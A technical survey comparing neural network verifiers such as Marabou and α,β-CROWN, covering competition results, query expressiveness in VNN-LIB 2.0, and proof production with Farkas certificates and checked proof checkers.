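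PyRAT again used the machine without a GPU, so a CPU tool still came third. NNV had moved to a GPU machine, but only one of its methods uses the GPU, and that method gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs. nnenum, the remaining entrant that relies on linear programs on a CPU, fell to sixth, or fifth under the organisers' alternative scoring scheme. The regular track had grown from 12 benchmarks to 16, so the two years' totals are not comparable.

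No entrant in 2024 or 2025 relied mainly on mixed-integer programming, as MIPVerify and Venus do. The method still appears in the competition as a component, for example in α,β-CROWN, which uses it for smaller networks.

Marabou was absent from the 2025 competition, so that year's results don't show how it would have performed. Its absence also doesn't mean that its developers had abandoned it. One of them, Omri Isac, taught a tutorial on verifying networks with Marabou on 15 September 2026, according to the proceedings of the formal-methods conference FMCAD (2026).

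Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the results of the seventh competition would be presented in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026, and that the procedures would be similar to those of the previous two years. The report on that edition by Ladner and colleagues includes the α,β-CROWN team's description, and NNV's developers had said they would take part. Marabou's last confirmed entry was in 2024.

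### Who chooses the benchmarks, and how long a query may run

The competing teams also vote on which benchmarks count. Any team can propose one, and in 2024 a benchmark needed votes from half of the teams to join the regular track. VNN-COMP's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, describes a vote by the entrants for 2026 as well. Voting this way favours queries that most of the tools can already read.

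Entrants also compete partly on benchmarks they proposed themselves. Apart from its zero on safeNLP, Marabou scored lowest on nn4sys, cifar100 and tinyimagenet. The α,β-CROWN team proposed all three, nn4sys with collaborators at Northeastern University. The Marabou team proposed dist-shift, where Marabou scored 97.2. Without the α,β-CROWN team's three benchmarks, the totals would be 900 for α,β-CROWN, 866 for PyRAT, 694 for Marabou and 561 for nnenum. The order would stay the same, but Marabou would have 77% of α,β-CROWN's total instead of 63%.

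The proposers also chose which images to include. To make the cifar100 benchmark harder, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could verify without splitting. This took easy points away from their own tool, but it also removed the images that a slower verifier had the best chance of verifying. Marabou's zero on cifar100 therefore means only that it verified none of the harder images. It may still be able to verify easier images on a network of that size.

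Teams must choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, and some tune more than others. PyRAT's developers select different modes for different benchmarks, and NNV's developers also tailor their approach to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition version in a separate repository and asks people to use the main version for anything other than reproducing the results. The Marabou team describes using one strategy for every query, and NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning. Some of the gap between Marabou and the leaders may therefore reflect differences in tuning, though NeuralSAT's second place suggests that a tool can do well without it. Brix and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for later editions.

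The six-hour limit on each benchmark has a larger effect on the comparison with SMT solvers. With 200 instances in a benchmark, it leaves at most a couple of minutes per query. If the order of the instances is as it appears, the ACAS Xu instances that Marabou could not finish in 116 seconds include properties 5, 6 and 9. Reluplex solved all three in 2017 but took 50 hours on property 6. The competition cannot show whether Marabou would have finished these in ten minutes or ten hours.

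The number of queries solved in two minutes is a poor guide for an engineer who has to certify a single controller and may be willing to wait for days. However, a longer limit would not necessarily favour Marabou, because GPU tools can also use the extra time. α,β-CROWN, for example, took most of a day to complete its quadrotor proofs.

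## Which questions each kind of verifier can express

The competition compares tools on queries that most of them can parse. Queries about two networks at once, a hidden neuron, or a relation between inputs and outputs usually had to be rewritten before they could be included. Marabou's developers base much of their argument for the tool on queries like these.

### What each family accepts

A Marabou query is a list of variables and constraints on them. Wu and colleagues sort the constraints into bounds on single variables, linear equations and inequalities, piecewise-linear constraints such as ReLU and max, and other non-linear constraints such as sigmoid. The first version supported only two non-linear constraints, ReLU and max, while Marabou 2.0 supports more than ten types. The Python interface also accepts a disjunction (an "or") directly, as a list of alternatives, each with one or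 more linear constraints. Every neuron has its own variable, so a user can require a hidden ReLU to be active by setting the lower bound of its input to 0.

Marabou does not require a network file. Decima, a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, is hard to write in ONNX, so researchers entered it in Python, constraint by constraint. They asked whether a user could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this was impossible for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined and found violations for some others. It could still use bound propagation because it infers a network's layers from the constraints. Other researchers have used rounding and clipping constraints to encode quantised networks, which compute with integers. Marabou has also helped find the smallest change to a network's weights that corrects a wrong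 answer, using a query in which the weights are unknown and the input is fixed.

A MILP model also allows linear constraints on any of its variables. It can require an input to be a whole number, which suits yes-or-no inputs, but it cannot exactly represent a curved function such as a sigmoid. When Marabou passes a query to Gurobi, it encodes the piecewise-linear constraints exactly and replaces the other functions with a convex relaxation. An UNSAT answer is then still valid, but a solution may be one that the real network cannot produce. Packaged MILP verifiers can support far fewer questions than MILP can express. MIPVerify answers only robustness questions about classifiers, so a user with a different question has to write the model by hand.

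α,β-CROWN starts from a function instead of a list of constraints. In the competition's format, Ladner and colleagues explain, the input region and the output condition can each be a disjunction of conjunctions, so one query can cover several separate boxes of inputs. To constrain a hidden neuron in this format, someone first has to turn that neuron into an extra output.

| Feature of the query | Marabou | MILP model | α,β-CROWN |
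|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between inputs and outputs | Linear constraint | Linear constraint | Extra layer that copies the inputs to the output |
| Condition on a hidden neuron | Bound or linear constraint | Bound or linear constraint | Neuron becomes an extra output |
| Disjunction | Case split | Extra 0/1 variables | Separate subproblems in a batch |
| ReLU, max | Exact | Exact | Linear bounds and splitting |
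| Sigmoid, tanh | Relaxation, refined step by step | Relaxation | Linear bounds and splitting |
| Sine, cosine | No refinement mode | Relaxation | Linear bounds and splitting |

### Conditions that must hold together

Many violations are conjunctions, meaning that several conditions have to hold at the same input. In the earlier example, y₁ = x and y₂ = 1 − x both had to reach 0.6 at the same x between 0 and 1. Simplex shows directly that this is impossible, while a tool that bounds each output separately needs a split.

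Bound propagation can avoid the split by adding the two conditions before it bounds anything. At a violating input, y₁ − 0.6 and y₂ − 0.6 are both zero or more, so for any weight w ≥ 0

(y₁ − 0.6) + w(y₂ − 0.6) ≥ 0.

The left side equals (1 − w)x + 0.4w − 0.6, and one backward pass gives its maximum over the input range. With w = 1, the left side is −0.2 for every x, so no violation exists. Any w strictly between 2/3 and 3/2 also gives a negative maximum, so a few gradient steps could find one.

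One split takes little work, but the work grows with the number of inputs. Let y₁ be the average of two inputs between 0 and 1, and let y₂ = 1 − y₁ as before. The outputs still sum to 1, and w = 1 still settles the query in one pass. A tool that bounds each output separately and halves the two inputs in turn needs 14 boxes before it can rule out one of the outputs in every box.

Other tools keep the relation between outputs without simplex. PyRAT represents sets of values as zonotopes, in which each quantity is a linear function of shared symbols. In the one-input example, y₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e and y₂ = 0.5 − 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1, so e cancels when the two are added. PyRAT's developers credit this representation for the tool's ability to handle relations between several inputs and networks in the 2026 competition. Clipping, which Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, uses a condition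 on the outputs to narrow the input range. In the example, y₁ ≥ 0.6 means x ≥ 0.6, so y₂ is at most 0.4.

A competition benchmark on object detection has the same structure on a larger scale. Its network is a small version of YOLO, which detects objects by proposing boxes around them. The output describes five boxes in each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in all. The property holds if, for every allowed perturbation, at least one box identifies the object with enough confidence, so a violation needs every box to fail at once. A verifier can prove the property by showing that one particular box never fails. If no single box succeeds for all perturbations, the verifier has to split the problem into cases or reason about the boxes together. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties and PyRAT proved 50.

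### Alternatives and how they multiply

A disjunction is harder to refute than a conjunction because the verifier has to rule out every alternative. For example, local robustness for a classifier of ten digits is a disjunction of nine alternatives, one for each wrong class.

An SMT solver treats the disjunction as one more constraint to split on. It can delay that split until other constraints have ruled out some of the disjuncts, and any bound it derived before splitting holds in every branch.

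A MILP model needs extra 0/1 variables. Suppose a violation requires g₁ ≥ 0 or g₂ ≥ 0, and the verifier knows that g₁ is never below −M₁ and g₂ never below −M₂. One new variable b is enough:

g₁ ≥ −M₁(1 − b) and g₂ ≥ −M₂b.

Setting b = 1 enforces the first condition and drops the second, and b = 0 does the reverse. As with ReLUs, the relaxation is loose when M₁ and M₂ are large. At b = ½, it allows g₁ = −M₁/2 and g₂ = −M₂/2, although neither condition holds there.

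GPU tools can bound each alternative as a separate row of a batch. For nine wrong classes this takes little extra computation, because the rows share the network's weights. Batching works less well when a query combines many disjunctions. A violation of the form (A₁ or B₁) and (A₂ or B₂) expands into four conjunctions: A₁ and A₂, A₁ and B₂, B₁ and A₂, B₁ and B₂. With k such choices, a query written as a disjunction of conjunctions has to list all 2ᵏ of them, which is 1,048,576 for twenty choices.

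A solver that keeps each either/or constraint as a disjunction may not have to check every combination of cases. Suppose twenty inputs lie between 0 and 1, each must be at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and their sum must be at least 19.5. Any nineteen of them add up to at most 19, so the remaining one must be at least 0.5. This rules out "at most 0.1" for every input and leaves only one of the 1,048,576 combinations before any splitting. Marabou's preprocessor propagates bounds through all the constraints in this way, and removes a piecewise-linear constraint when only one of its cases remains possible. A tool given a list with one box per combination would have to bound up to about a million boxes, although it would rule out all but one with a single bound each.

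The advantage depends on the constraints ruling out choices early. Otherwise, an SMT solver may face exponentially many cases, as it may with ReLUs.

### Building the property into the network

There is a way to give a GPU tool a complicated condition without expanding it. The minimum of two numbers needs only one ReLU:

min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

An extra layer can compute min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a). Both numbers are at least zero exactly when their minimum is, so this layer turns a conjunction of two conditions into a condition on one output. Similarly, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) turns a disjunction into one condition. A conjunction of twenty two-way disjunctions then takes 39 extra ReLUs (20 for the maxima and 19 to combine them) instead of about a million separate conjunctions.

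The new ReLU also gives bound propagation a way to reason jointly. In the example with two outputs, a = x − 0.6 and b = 0.4 − x. An upper bound on the minimum needs a lower bound on the ReLU, and α-CROWN's adjustable line α(b − a) gives

min(a, b) ≤ b − α(b − a) = αa + (1 − α)b.

The slope α is therefore the weight on the first condition, and 1 − α is the weight on the second. With α = ½, the bound is −0.1 for every x, so the tool refutes the query without a split. α-CROWN can do this by adjusting an existing slope, where simplex uses its multipliers. The worst case remains, since each added ReLU may be unstable and need splitting.

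Some of the competition's benchmarks also move part of the property into the network, but they do so because VNN-LIB could not express it at the time. In linearizenn, the taxiway benchmark that Marabou solved completely in 2024, the proposers had to compare a controller's output with a linear function of its input. They added a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the hidden layers to the output, and a linear layer that computes the difference. The ml4acopf benchmark uses a network that predicts how to run a power grid. Its proposers had to check whether the predictions satisfy physical constraints that contain sines, cosines and products, so they made the calculation of the violations a second part of the network.

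For nn4sys, the proposers went further and changed the system they were verifying. A learned database index uses a tree of networks, where the first network's prediction selects which network runs next. Verifiers handled this switch poorly or not at all, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. Marabou could in principle encode the switch as a disjunction with one alternative for each second-stage network, but the search would have to cover every network that the input region can reach.

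*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives two objections to merged networks. If a query uses two copies of a network, a solver that sees only the merged version cannot reuse the bounds of one copy for the other. The proof also covers the merged file rather than the one that runs in deployment. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, automates some of the merging by combining the network and the query into one model. Its results give little evidence of how well this works, because a late bug invalidated its counterexamples.

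### VNN-LIB and its second version

VNN-LIB began as a subset of SMT-LIB, the language that general SMT solvers read. A version 1.0 file assumes one network, names its inputs X0, X1, ... and its outputs Y0, Y1, ..., and asserts conditions on them. Roy and colleagues point out that nobody had formally defined its syntax, so developers wrote parsers that accepted incompatible variants. Published accounts also differ on what the format allowed. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Both may be describing what particular tools accepted.

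A version 2.0 query has three parts: a version number, a list of network declarations, and a list of assertions. The declarations remove several of the old limits:

- A network can have several inputs and outputs, such as an image together with data about it.
- A declaration can name a hidden value inside the network, and the assertions can then constrain it.
- A query can declare several networks and mark one as equal to another, meaning the same model file, or as isomorphic to it, meaning the same structure with different weights.

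These marks let a solver transfer bounds between copies. A proof of monotonicity needs two equal copies, since it compares the outputs for a smaller and a larger input. Isomorphic copies suit a comparison between a network and its retrained version.

Assertions can nest "and" and "or", so twenty two-way choices take twenty lines instead of a million. They can also relate any declared variables, including inputs to outputs, so linearizenn would no longer need its skip connection. The grammar allows products of variables but not sine or cosine, so ml4acopf would still need its second part. The language has no quantifiers, so a query can only express whether some input satisfies all the assertions. This excludes questions such as whether a safe action exists for every state.

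Roy and colleagues published the foundations of version 2.0 in May 2026, with a formalisation in the proof assistant Agda. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track had both version 1.0 and version 2.0 files, and four benchmarks in the extended track had only version 2.0 files. Not all tools fully support version 2.0, and some used the version 1.0 files when they could not handle a construct in the newer ones. The organisers intend to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

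The VNN-LIB developers expect tools to support different parts of the language, so *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* defines named subsets of it and a standard command by which a verifier reports what it supports. The developers also provide parsers, which they measured as 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. Marabou 2.0's VNN-LIB parser predates the new version, but its Python interface already supported several networks, hidden neurons and mixed constraints.

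### Functions with no straight pieces

GPU tools accept a wider range of functions than simplex-based SMT solvers do. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it linear in each, but a sigmoid has no straight pieces, so no finite number of cases makes it exactly linear.

For sigmoid and tanh, Marabou has a mode that refines the problem in rounds. The solver first replaces the curve with linear constraints that enclose it and looks for a solution. If it finds one in which a sigmoid's input is 0 and its output is 0.7, that point is off the curve, because the true output is 0.5. The solver then adds linear constraints that exclude the point but not the curve, and tries again. When Wu and colleagues described the mode, it covered only those two functions. Marabou's failure on König's sigmoid networks also showed that supporting a function does not guarantee useful results.

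Bound propagation needs only a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound for each operation. The backward pass then works as it does for ReLUs, so developers can add a new function without redesigning the solver. α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds with a method called GenBaB, which splits the range of an operation's input and computes new linear bounds on each part. Transformers contain softmax, which divides exponentials by their sum, and they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers to encourage work on such operations.

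In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties on the vision transformers, PyRAT proved 70, and NeuralSAT proved 63. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound answers. These vision transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. On ml4acopf α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances and PyRAT solved 40. Marabou's 2024 entry, as noted earlier, was unsound on the vision transformers.

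### Results on disjunctive and multi-network queries

No published experiment appears to run an SMT solver, a MILP solver and a GPU tool on the same strongly disjunctive queries. The nearest evidence comes from GPU tools and a few others in the 2026 competition, but Marabou was not among the 13 entrants. The published tests of Marabou on multi-step robot queries compare it with gradient-based searches and an older version of itself.

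The SAT ReLU benchmark turns random logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a conjunction of clauses, and each clause is a disjunction of three variables or their negations, such as "p or not q or r". One ReLU can represent this clause because max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A second group of neurons penalises inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. The proposer knew the answers in advance.

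| Tool | Correct proofs (UNSAT) | Correct counterexamples (SAT) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 |

NeuralSAT's result was expected, since it learns clauses from failed cases as SMT solvers do. α,β-CROWN also solved everything, which suggests that branch and bound can handle heavily disjunctive queries once they are encoded in a network. nnenum, which solves linear programs on a CPU, did far worse, but this does not show how Marabou would do, because it searches differently. The formulas are also small for a dedicated Boolean solver, so the benchmark does not show where the GPU tools would start to fail.

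The four benchmarks written only in VNN-LIB 2.0, with 50 instances each, test the new constructs more directly. Ladner and colleagues do not describe them, but the names of two indicate that they cover isomorphic networks and monotonicity, both for ACAS Xu. The table gives UNSAT and SAT answers, in that order, and a dash means the tool has no result.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA | NNV |
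|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 + 4 | 40 + 0 | 28 + 4 | – |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 47 | 0 + 50 |
| Non-linear adaptive cruise control | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | – | 18 + 1 |
| Multimodal "smart turn" | 0 + 50 | – | – | – |

Two of the benchmarks contain only instances that have counterexamples, which an attack may find without any verification, so they show only that the tools could read the queries. The isomorphic networks and the cruise controller required proofs, and α,β-CROWN answered every instance of both. On the cruise controller, however, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT must have given opposite answers to at least one instance, and the organisers penalised neither. In 2024, the need to query two networks together was one of the clearest reasons to choose Marabou. By 2026, at least one GPU tool could read such queries in a standard format and prove many of them,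 though only on networks as small as ACAS Xu's.

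## Producing proofs that an independent program can check

Marabou's developers also argue that their tool is easier to trust because it can produce a proof of an UNSAT answer. A SAT answer needs no proof, since anyone can check its counterexample by running it through the network. Without a proof, users who rely on an UNSAT answer have to trust the verifier's code, its arithmetic and every library it calls.

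A proof records the verifier's reasoning in steps simple enough for a small separate program, the checker, to test each one. Bugs in the verifier then cannot cause a wrong result to be accepted, as long as the checker rejects faulty proofs. Proving the verifier's own code correct is impractical. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) calls this close to infeasible for Marabou, a complex library that runs on several platforms.

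*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* points out that, unless NP equals coNP, proof length for some UNSAT queries must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the query, whichever tool writes the proof. Whether NP equals coNP is an open problem, but most complexity theorists expect that they are not equal.

### A certificate for one closed case

The two-ReLU network from the comparison of speeds shows what a proof contains. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its output is y = h₁ + h₂, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the query asks whether y can reach 2.5. In the case where the first neuron is inactive, h₁ = 0, and five constraints are enough to rule out a violation:

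| Constraint | Multiplier | Constraint after multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ≤ y | 1 | 2.5 ≤ y |
| y = h₂ | 1 | y = h₂ |
| h₂ ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 | 1 | h₂ ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | ½ | ½x₁ ≤ ½ |
| −x₂ ≤ 1 | ½ | −½x₂ ≤ ½ |

Adding the last column cancels every variable and leaves 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false, so no input satisfies all five constraints. A checker only needs to redo the addition and confirm that no inequality has a negative multiplier, since that would reverse the inequality.

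By the Farkas lemma, a set of constraints Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when some vector λ satisfies λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. In the example, λᵀb = −2.5 + 0 + 1 + ½ + ½ = −0.5. The checker in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests only these three conditions before accepting that a case is infeasible.

A simplex solver finds the multipliers in the course of its ordinary work. Let s be the amount by which h₂ falls short of its upper limit, so that s ≥ 0 and h₂ = ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 − s. After a few pivots the solver holds the equation

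y = ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 − s.

The solver needs to raise y to 2.5, but x₁ is already at its upper limit of 1, x₂ is at its lower limit of −1 and s is at 0, so no change on the right-hand side can raise y above 2. The solver stops and returns UNSAT. The absolute values of the coefficients in the final equation, ½, ½ and 1, are the multipliers for the limits on x₁, x₂ and h₂. The certificate therefore requires no further search, only a record of how the solver built that equation from the original ones.

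### How Marabou assembles a whole proof

Marabou stores a query as a set of equations A·V = 0, where V lists the variables, with a lower and an upper limit on each variable. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* adapts the Farkas lemma to this form. A certificate is a vector w with one number for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results to get a single equation whose right side is zero. It then finds the largest possible value of the left side by setting each variable with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and each variable with a negative coefficient to its lower limit. If that value is below zero, the equation cannot hold.

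The entries of w may be positive or negative, because an equation stays true when both sides are multiplied by a negative number. At worst, then, rounding a certificate produces a left side that no longer stays below zero, and it cannot make the certificate prove something false.

Each certificate proves only one case, so a complete proof is a tree of case splits with a vector w at each leaf for the constraints that apply there. The two-ReLU query has three leaves, so its proof needs three vectors.

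Reasoning about the ReLUs requires another kind of step. In the case above, the equation z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the limits on the inputs give z₂ ≤ 2, so h₂ ≤ 2, because a ReLU's output cannot exceed a non-negative upper limit on its input. No combination of linear equations yields this conclusion, so Marabou stores it as a lemma containing the vector that proves z₂ ≤ 2 and the name of the rule that extends the limit to h₂. The leaf then needs only the equation h₁ + h₂ − y = 0. With h₁ ≤ 0, h₂ ≤ 2 and y ≥ 2.5, the left side is at most −0.5, which contradicts the equation and closes the case.

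Desmartin and colleagues list eight such rules for a ReLU. Each derives a bound on one variable from a bound on another, and none supplies the sloping upper edge of the triangle relaxation used in the table above. A proof restricted to these rules therefore uses a looser relaxation and may need extra splits in cases that the triangle relaxation would settle without splitting.

Simplex can tighten bounds many thousands of times during one run, and storing a proof for every change would exhaust memory. Marabou instead keeps two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. When an equation yields a tighter bound, the solver combines the vectors of the variables in that equation and adds the vector for the equation. The new vector is enough to derive the bound directly from the bounds at the start of the case, so storage for n variables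 and m equations stays proportional to n × m however often the bounds change. Bounds that come from the ReLU rules are the exception, because each one is added to the proof as a lemma.

The checker first confirms that the query at the root of the tree is the one the user asked. It then checks that every split in the tree covers both states of a ReLU in the query, that every lemma follows a permitted rule, and that every leaf's vector gives a negative maximum. It never divides, so it is less prone to numerical problems than the solver. If a leaf fails, the checker can pass that leaf's constraints to cvc5, a general SMT solver with sounder arithmetic.

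Marabou's proof leaves out the preprocessing that simplifies a query before recording starts, so an error there would go undetected. This can matter a great deal for the heavily constrained queries on which Marabou has an advantage. In the earlier example with twenty either/or inputs, preprocessing alone removed all but one of the 1,048,576 combinations. The 2022 method also covers only piecewise-linear activation functions, so a query with a sigmoid gets no certificate.

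### What a proof adds in time and memory

The first test used 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries and produced 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. Recording the proofs made it 5.7% slower on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 queries, and cvc5 then confirmed each one as UNSAT in under 20 seconds.

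The 5.7% overhead understates how much proof production slows Marabou. The experiment ran with several of its bound-tightening components switched off because they could not yet produce certificates. The figure therefore includes the time spent on proof bookkeeping but not the time those components would have saved.

Memory was a tighter limit than time when Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) tested the proof-producing version of Marabou in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. They ran it on 180 ACAS Xu queries with one CPU, 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query. It solved 123 and ran out of memory on the other 57. Proofs for the UNSAT queries it solved averaged about 302,000 vectors. On a network with 300 ReLUs and five outputs, each vector has about 605 entries, so an average proof would take up roughly 1.5 gigabytes if the solver stored every entry.

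Most of those vectors belong to lemmas that the proof never uses, because Marabou stores each lemma as soon as it learns it, before it is clear whether the lemma will help close a case. Isac and colleagues therefore trace each leaf's vector back to the lemmas it depends on, trace those lemmas back in turn, and delete the rest once the search has finished with that part of the tree. This step alone shrank the ACAS Xu proofs by 80%.

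The algorithm also removes lemmas that a contradiction doesn't need. The leaf in the worked example ends in 2.5 ≤ 2, a contradiction with a margin of 0.5. If the solver had learned the lemma x₁ ≤ 0.9, using it would give 2.5 ≤ 1.95, but the original limit of 1 is enough for a contradiction. The algorithm sorts a leaf's lemmas by how much each one contributes to the margin and drops them, smallest first, as long as the contradiction still holds.

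The table gives averages per query, before and after both steps, for the queries that every version solved. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | Solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66.4 → 7.8 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87.0 → 93.0 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| Digit classifier (cora) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
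| Max-pooling and leaky ReLU | 55,343 → 34,853 | 60.9 → 59.7 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

On the digit classifier, checking an unreduced proof took longer than finding it. The reduction made the solver 24% slower but cut the total time for solving and checking from about 2,900 seconds to about 1,850. Tracing dependencies also reduced the number of ACAS Xu queries that ran out of memory from 57 to zero. Of those queries, 25 returned UNSAT, three returned SAT, and 29 reached the time limit.

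The digit classifier is the largest network in these tests, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs (1,750 in all) and about 575,000 parameters. Isac and colleagues split each robustness query on it into nine, one for each wrong class, and all versions of the solver produced proofs for 104 of the resulting 189 queries. Four of the six benchmarks come from the competition, and Isac and colleagues state that these include every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably. The larger image classifiers in cifar100 and tinyimagenet are not included.

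### A checker with its own guarantee

Checking a proof still requires trusting the checker. Marabou's native checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so a bug or rounding error could in principle make it accept a bad proof. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement, Imarabou, in Imandra, an industrial programming language that is also a theorem prover. Imandra computes with real numbers to unlimited precision and can prove statements about the code it runs.

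Imarabou is a proof checker with a certified core, but it is not yet fully certified. Its developers used Imandra to prove that if a leaf passes the checker's test, the linear constraints at that leaf have no solution. They also proved that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every possibility and that all eight lemma rules are sound. Imandra found the proofs of the eight rules automatically. The developers left for future work a single theorem, combining these results, that the checker never accepts a proof of a false UNSAT answer.

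Imarabou's added certainty takes much more computation. On 90 UNSAT queries about a robot-navigation network, the native checker needed about 0.05 seconds per proof and Imarabou about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted all 90 proofs. Desmartin and colleagues expected exact arithmetic to be slower, but they attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to simplify the proofs about the code. At the same ratio, Imarabou would need more than a month to check each unreduced digit-classifier proof and about six days to check each reduced one.

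Another way to get an independent checker is to write proofs in a format that other programs already read. *PICID* (2025), which uses Marabou's proofs to speed up its search, translates them into Alethe, a general proof format for SMT solvers. The query's constraints become assumptions, and each lemma and leaf becomes a step that applies the Farkas lemma. Before Marabou writes a Farkas vector, it tests whether the vector proves the contradiction. If it doesn't, Marabou marks the case as delegated and leaves it to an external solver with more stable arithmetic, which either repairs the proof or exposes an error in the verifier.

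### Routes that do not start from Marabou's search

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes shortening proofs by shrinking the network first. CORA, the verifier from the Technical University of Munich, merges neurons whose outputs have similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer to account for the error. In the worked example, three of the network's five hidden neurons have outputs in the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and connect to the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. The abstraction replaces all three with an unknown amount between −0.55 and −0.45, added to the output.

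A full proof then consists of a certificate that the smaller network is UNSAT and a certificate that every output of the original network is also a possible output of the smaller one. Marabou can supply the first certificate because an interval is a pair of linear inequalities. The checker verifies the second by rebuilding each merging step from the two networks and testing the arithmetic. Any verifier can decide whether the smaller network is UNSAT, and the proof-producing one runs only after an UNSAT answer. However, the 2025 paper leaves implementation and measurements to future work, so its only proof is for the five-neuron example.

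NeuralSAT's developers named proof generation as future work in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer followed up in 2025 with *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Their format records an UNSAT run as a tree of activation patterns, the combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier ruled out. Any tool that splits ReLUs can write such a tree, whatever method it used to bound each case, because the checker independently establishes that each leaf is impossible. The files can be much smaller than Marabou's, but the checker needs its own solver and must do work that a list of multipliers would make unnecessary. At one second per leaf, checking the 1.46 million leaves of the first Marabou experiment would take 17 days.

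Like Marabou, a mixed-integer solver combines linear constraints and splits cases, but it also adds cutting planes. VIPR, a certificate format for mixed-integer programs, has rules for each of these. A proof step may add up earlier constraints with suitable multipliers, round a constraint whose variables are all integers, or merge two cases that split an integer variable. The format could in principle certify an UNSAT answer from a pipeline like MIPVerify, but MIPVerify calls Gurobi, which does not write such certificates, and there seems to be no published neural network proof in the format. A VIPR proof would also have to justify the bounds l and u used in the encoding, since the verifier computes them before the mixed-integer search begins.

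*TorchLean* (2026) brings bound propagation into Lean, a proof assistant in which users write definitions and machine-checked proofs. It includes interval arithmetic, CROWN-style linear bounds, and a certificate checker that goes through the network's operations in order. The checker tests the bounds each operation receives, the local inequalities that replace each activation function, any constraints that fix a neuron's state, and finally the property itself. TorchLean uses the same representation of the network to run and verify it, so there is no conversion step outside the guarantee. This addresses a weakness in Marabou's proofs, which start from a query that has already been simplified.

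### Whether proofs favour simplex

Like simplex, bound propagation produces multipliers that combine constraints. For the case with h₁ = 0, the backward pass gave y ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1. It used the upper edge of the triangle with weight 1, which led to multipliers of ½ on the limits of both x₁ and x₂. Simplex found the same numbers.

*Incremental Certificate Learning* accepts both kinds of evidence in one proof. For a bound, its checker tests that the multipliers are not negative, that they combine the constraints into the function being bounded, and that the combined constant is no larger than the claimed bound. A case closes when the certified bound rules out a violation. Another rule merges the certified bounds of two cases into a lemma about the case they were split from.

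A β-CROWN record for one case would be no larger than a Marabou record. On a network with 300 ReLUs, a β-CROWN bound depends on at most 300 slopes and at most 300 split multipliers, while a Marabou vector has about 605 entries. Replaying the bound would take less work than finding it, because a checker needs only one backward pass with the final values and none of the gradient steps. Since the bound stays valid when the multipliers are not optimal, the tool could round them to save space, though this would make the bound slightly looser.

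What GPU tools lack is the rest of the proof. No published work appears to have α,β-CROWN write its multipliers to a file for a separate checker. Several things stand in the way:

- **Hidden bounds.** Each relaxation uses bounds l and u on a neuron's input, and each of those needs a certificate. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments the verifier computed most of them once, so the leaves could share about two lemmas per unstable neuron. Clip-and-Verify tightens them again in individual subproblems, and every such change would add lemmas.
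- **The number of cases.** The largest quadrotor proof took about 1.5 billion subproblems. If half of those were leaves and each needed only 100 bytes, the proof would fill 75 gigabytes.
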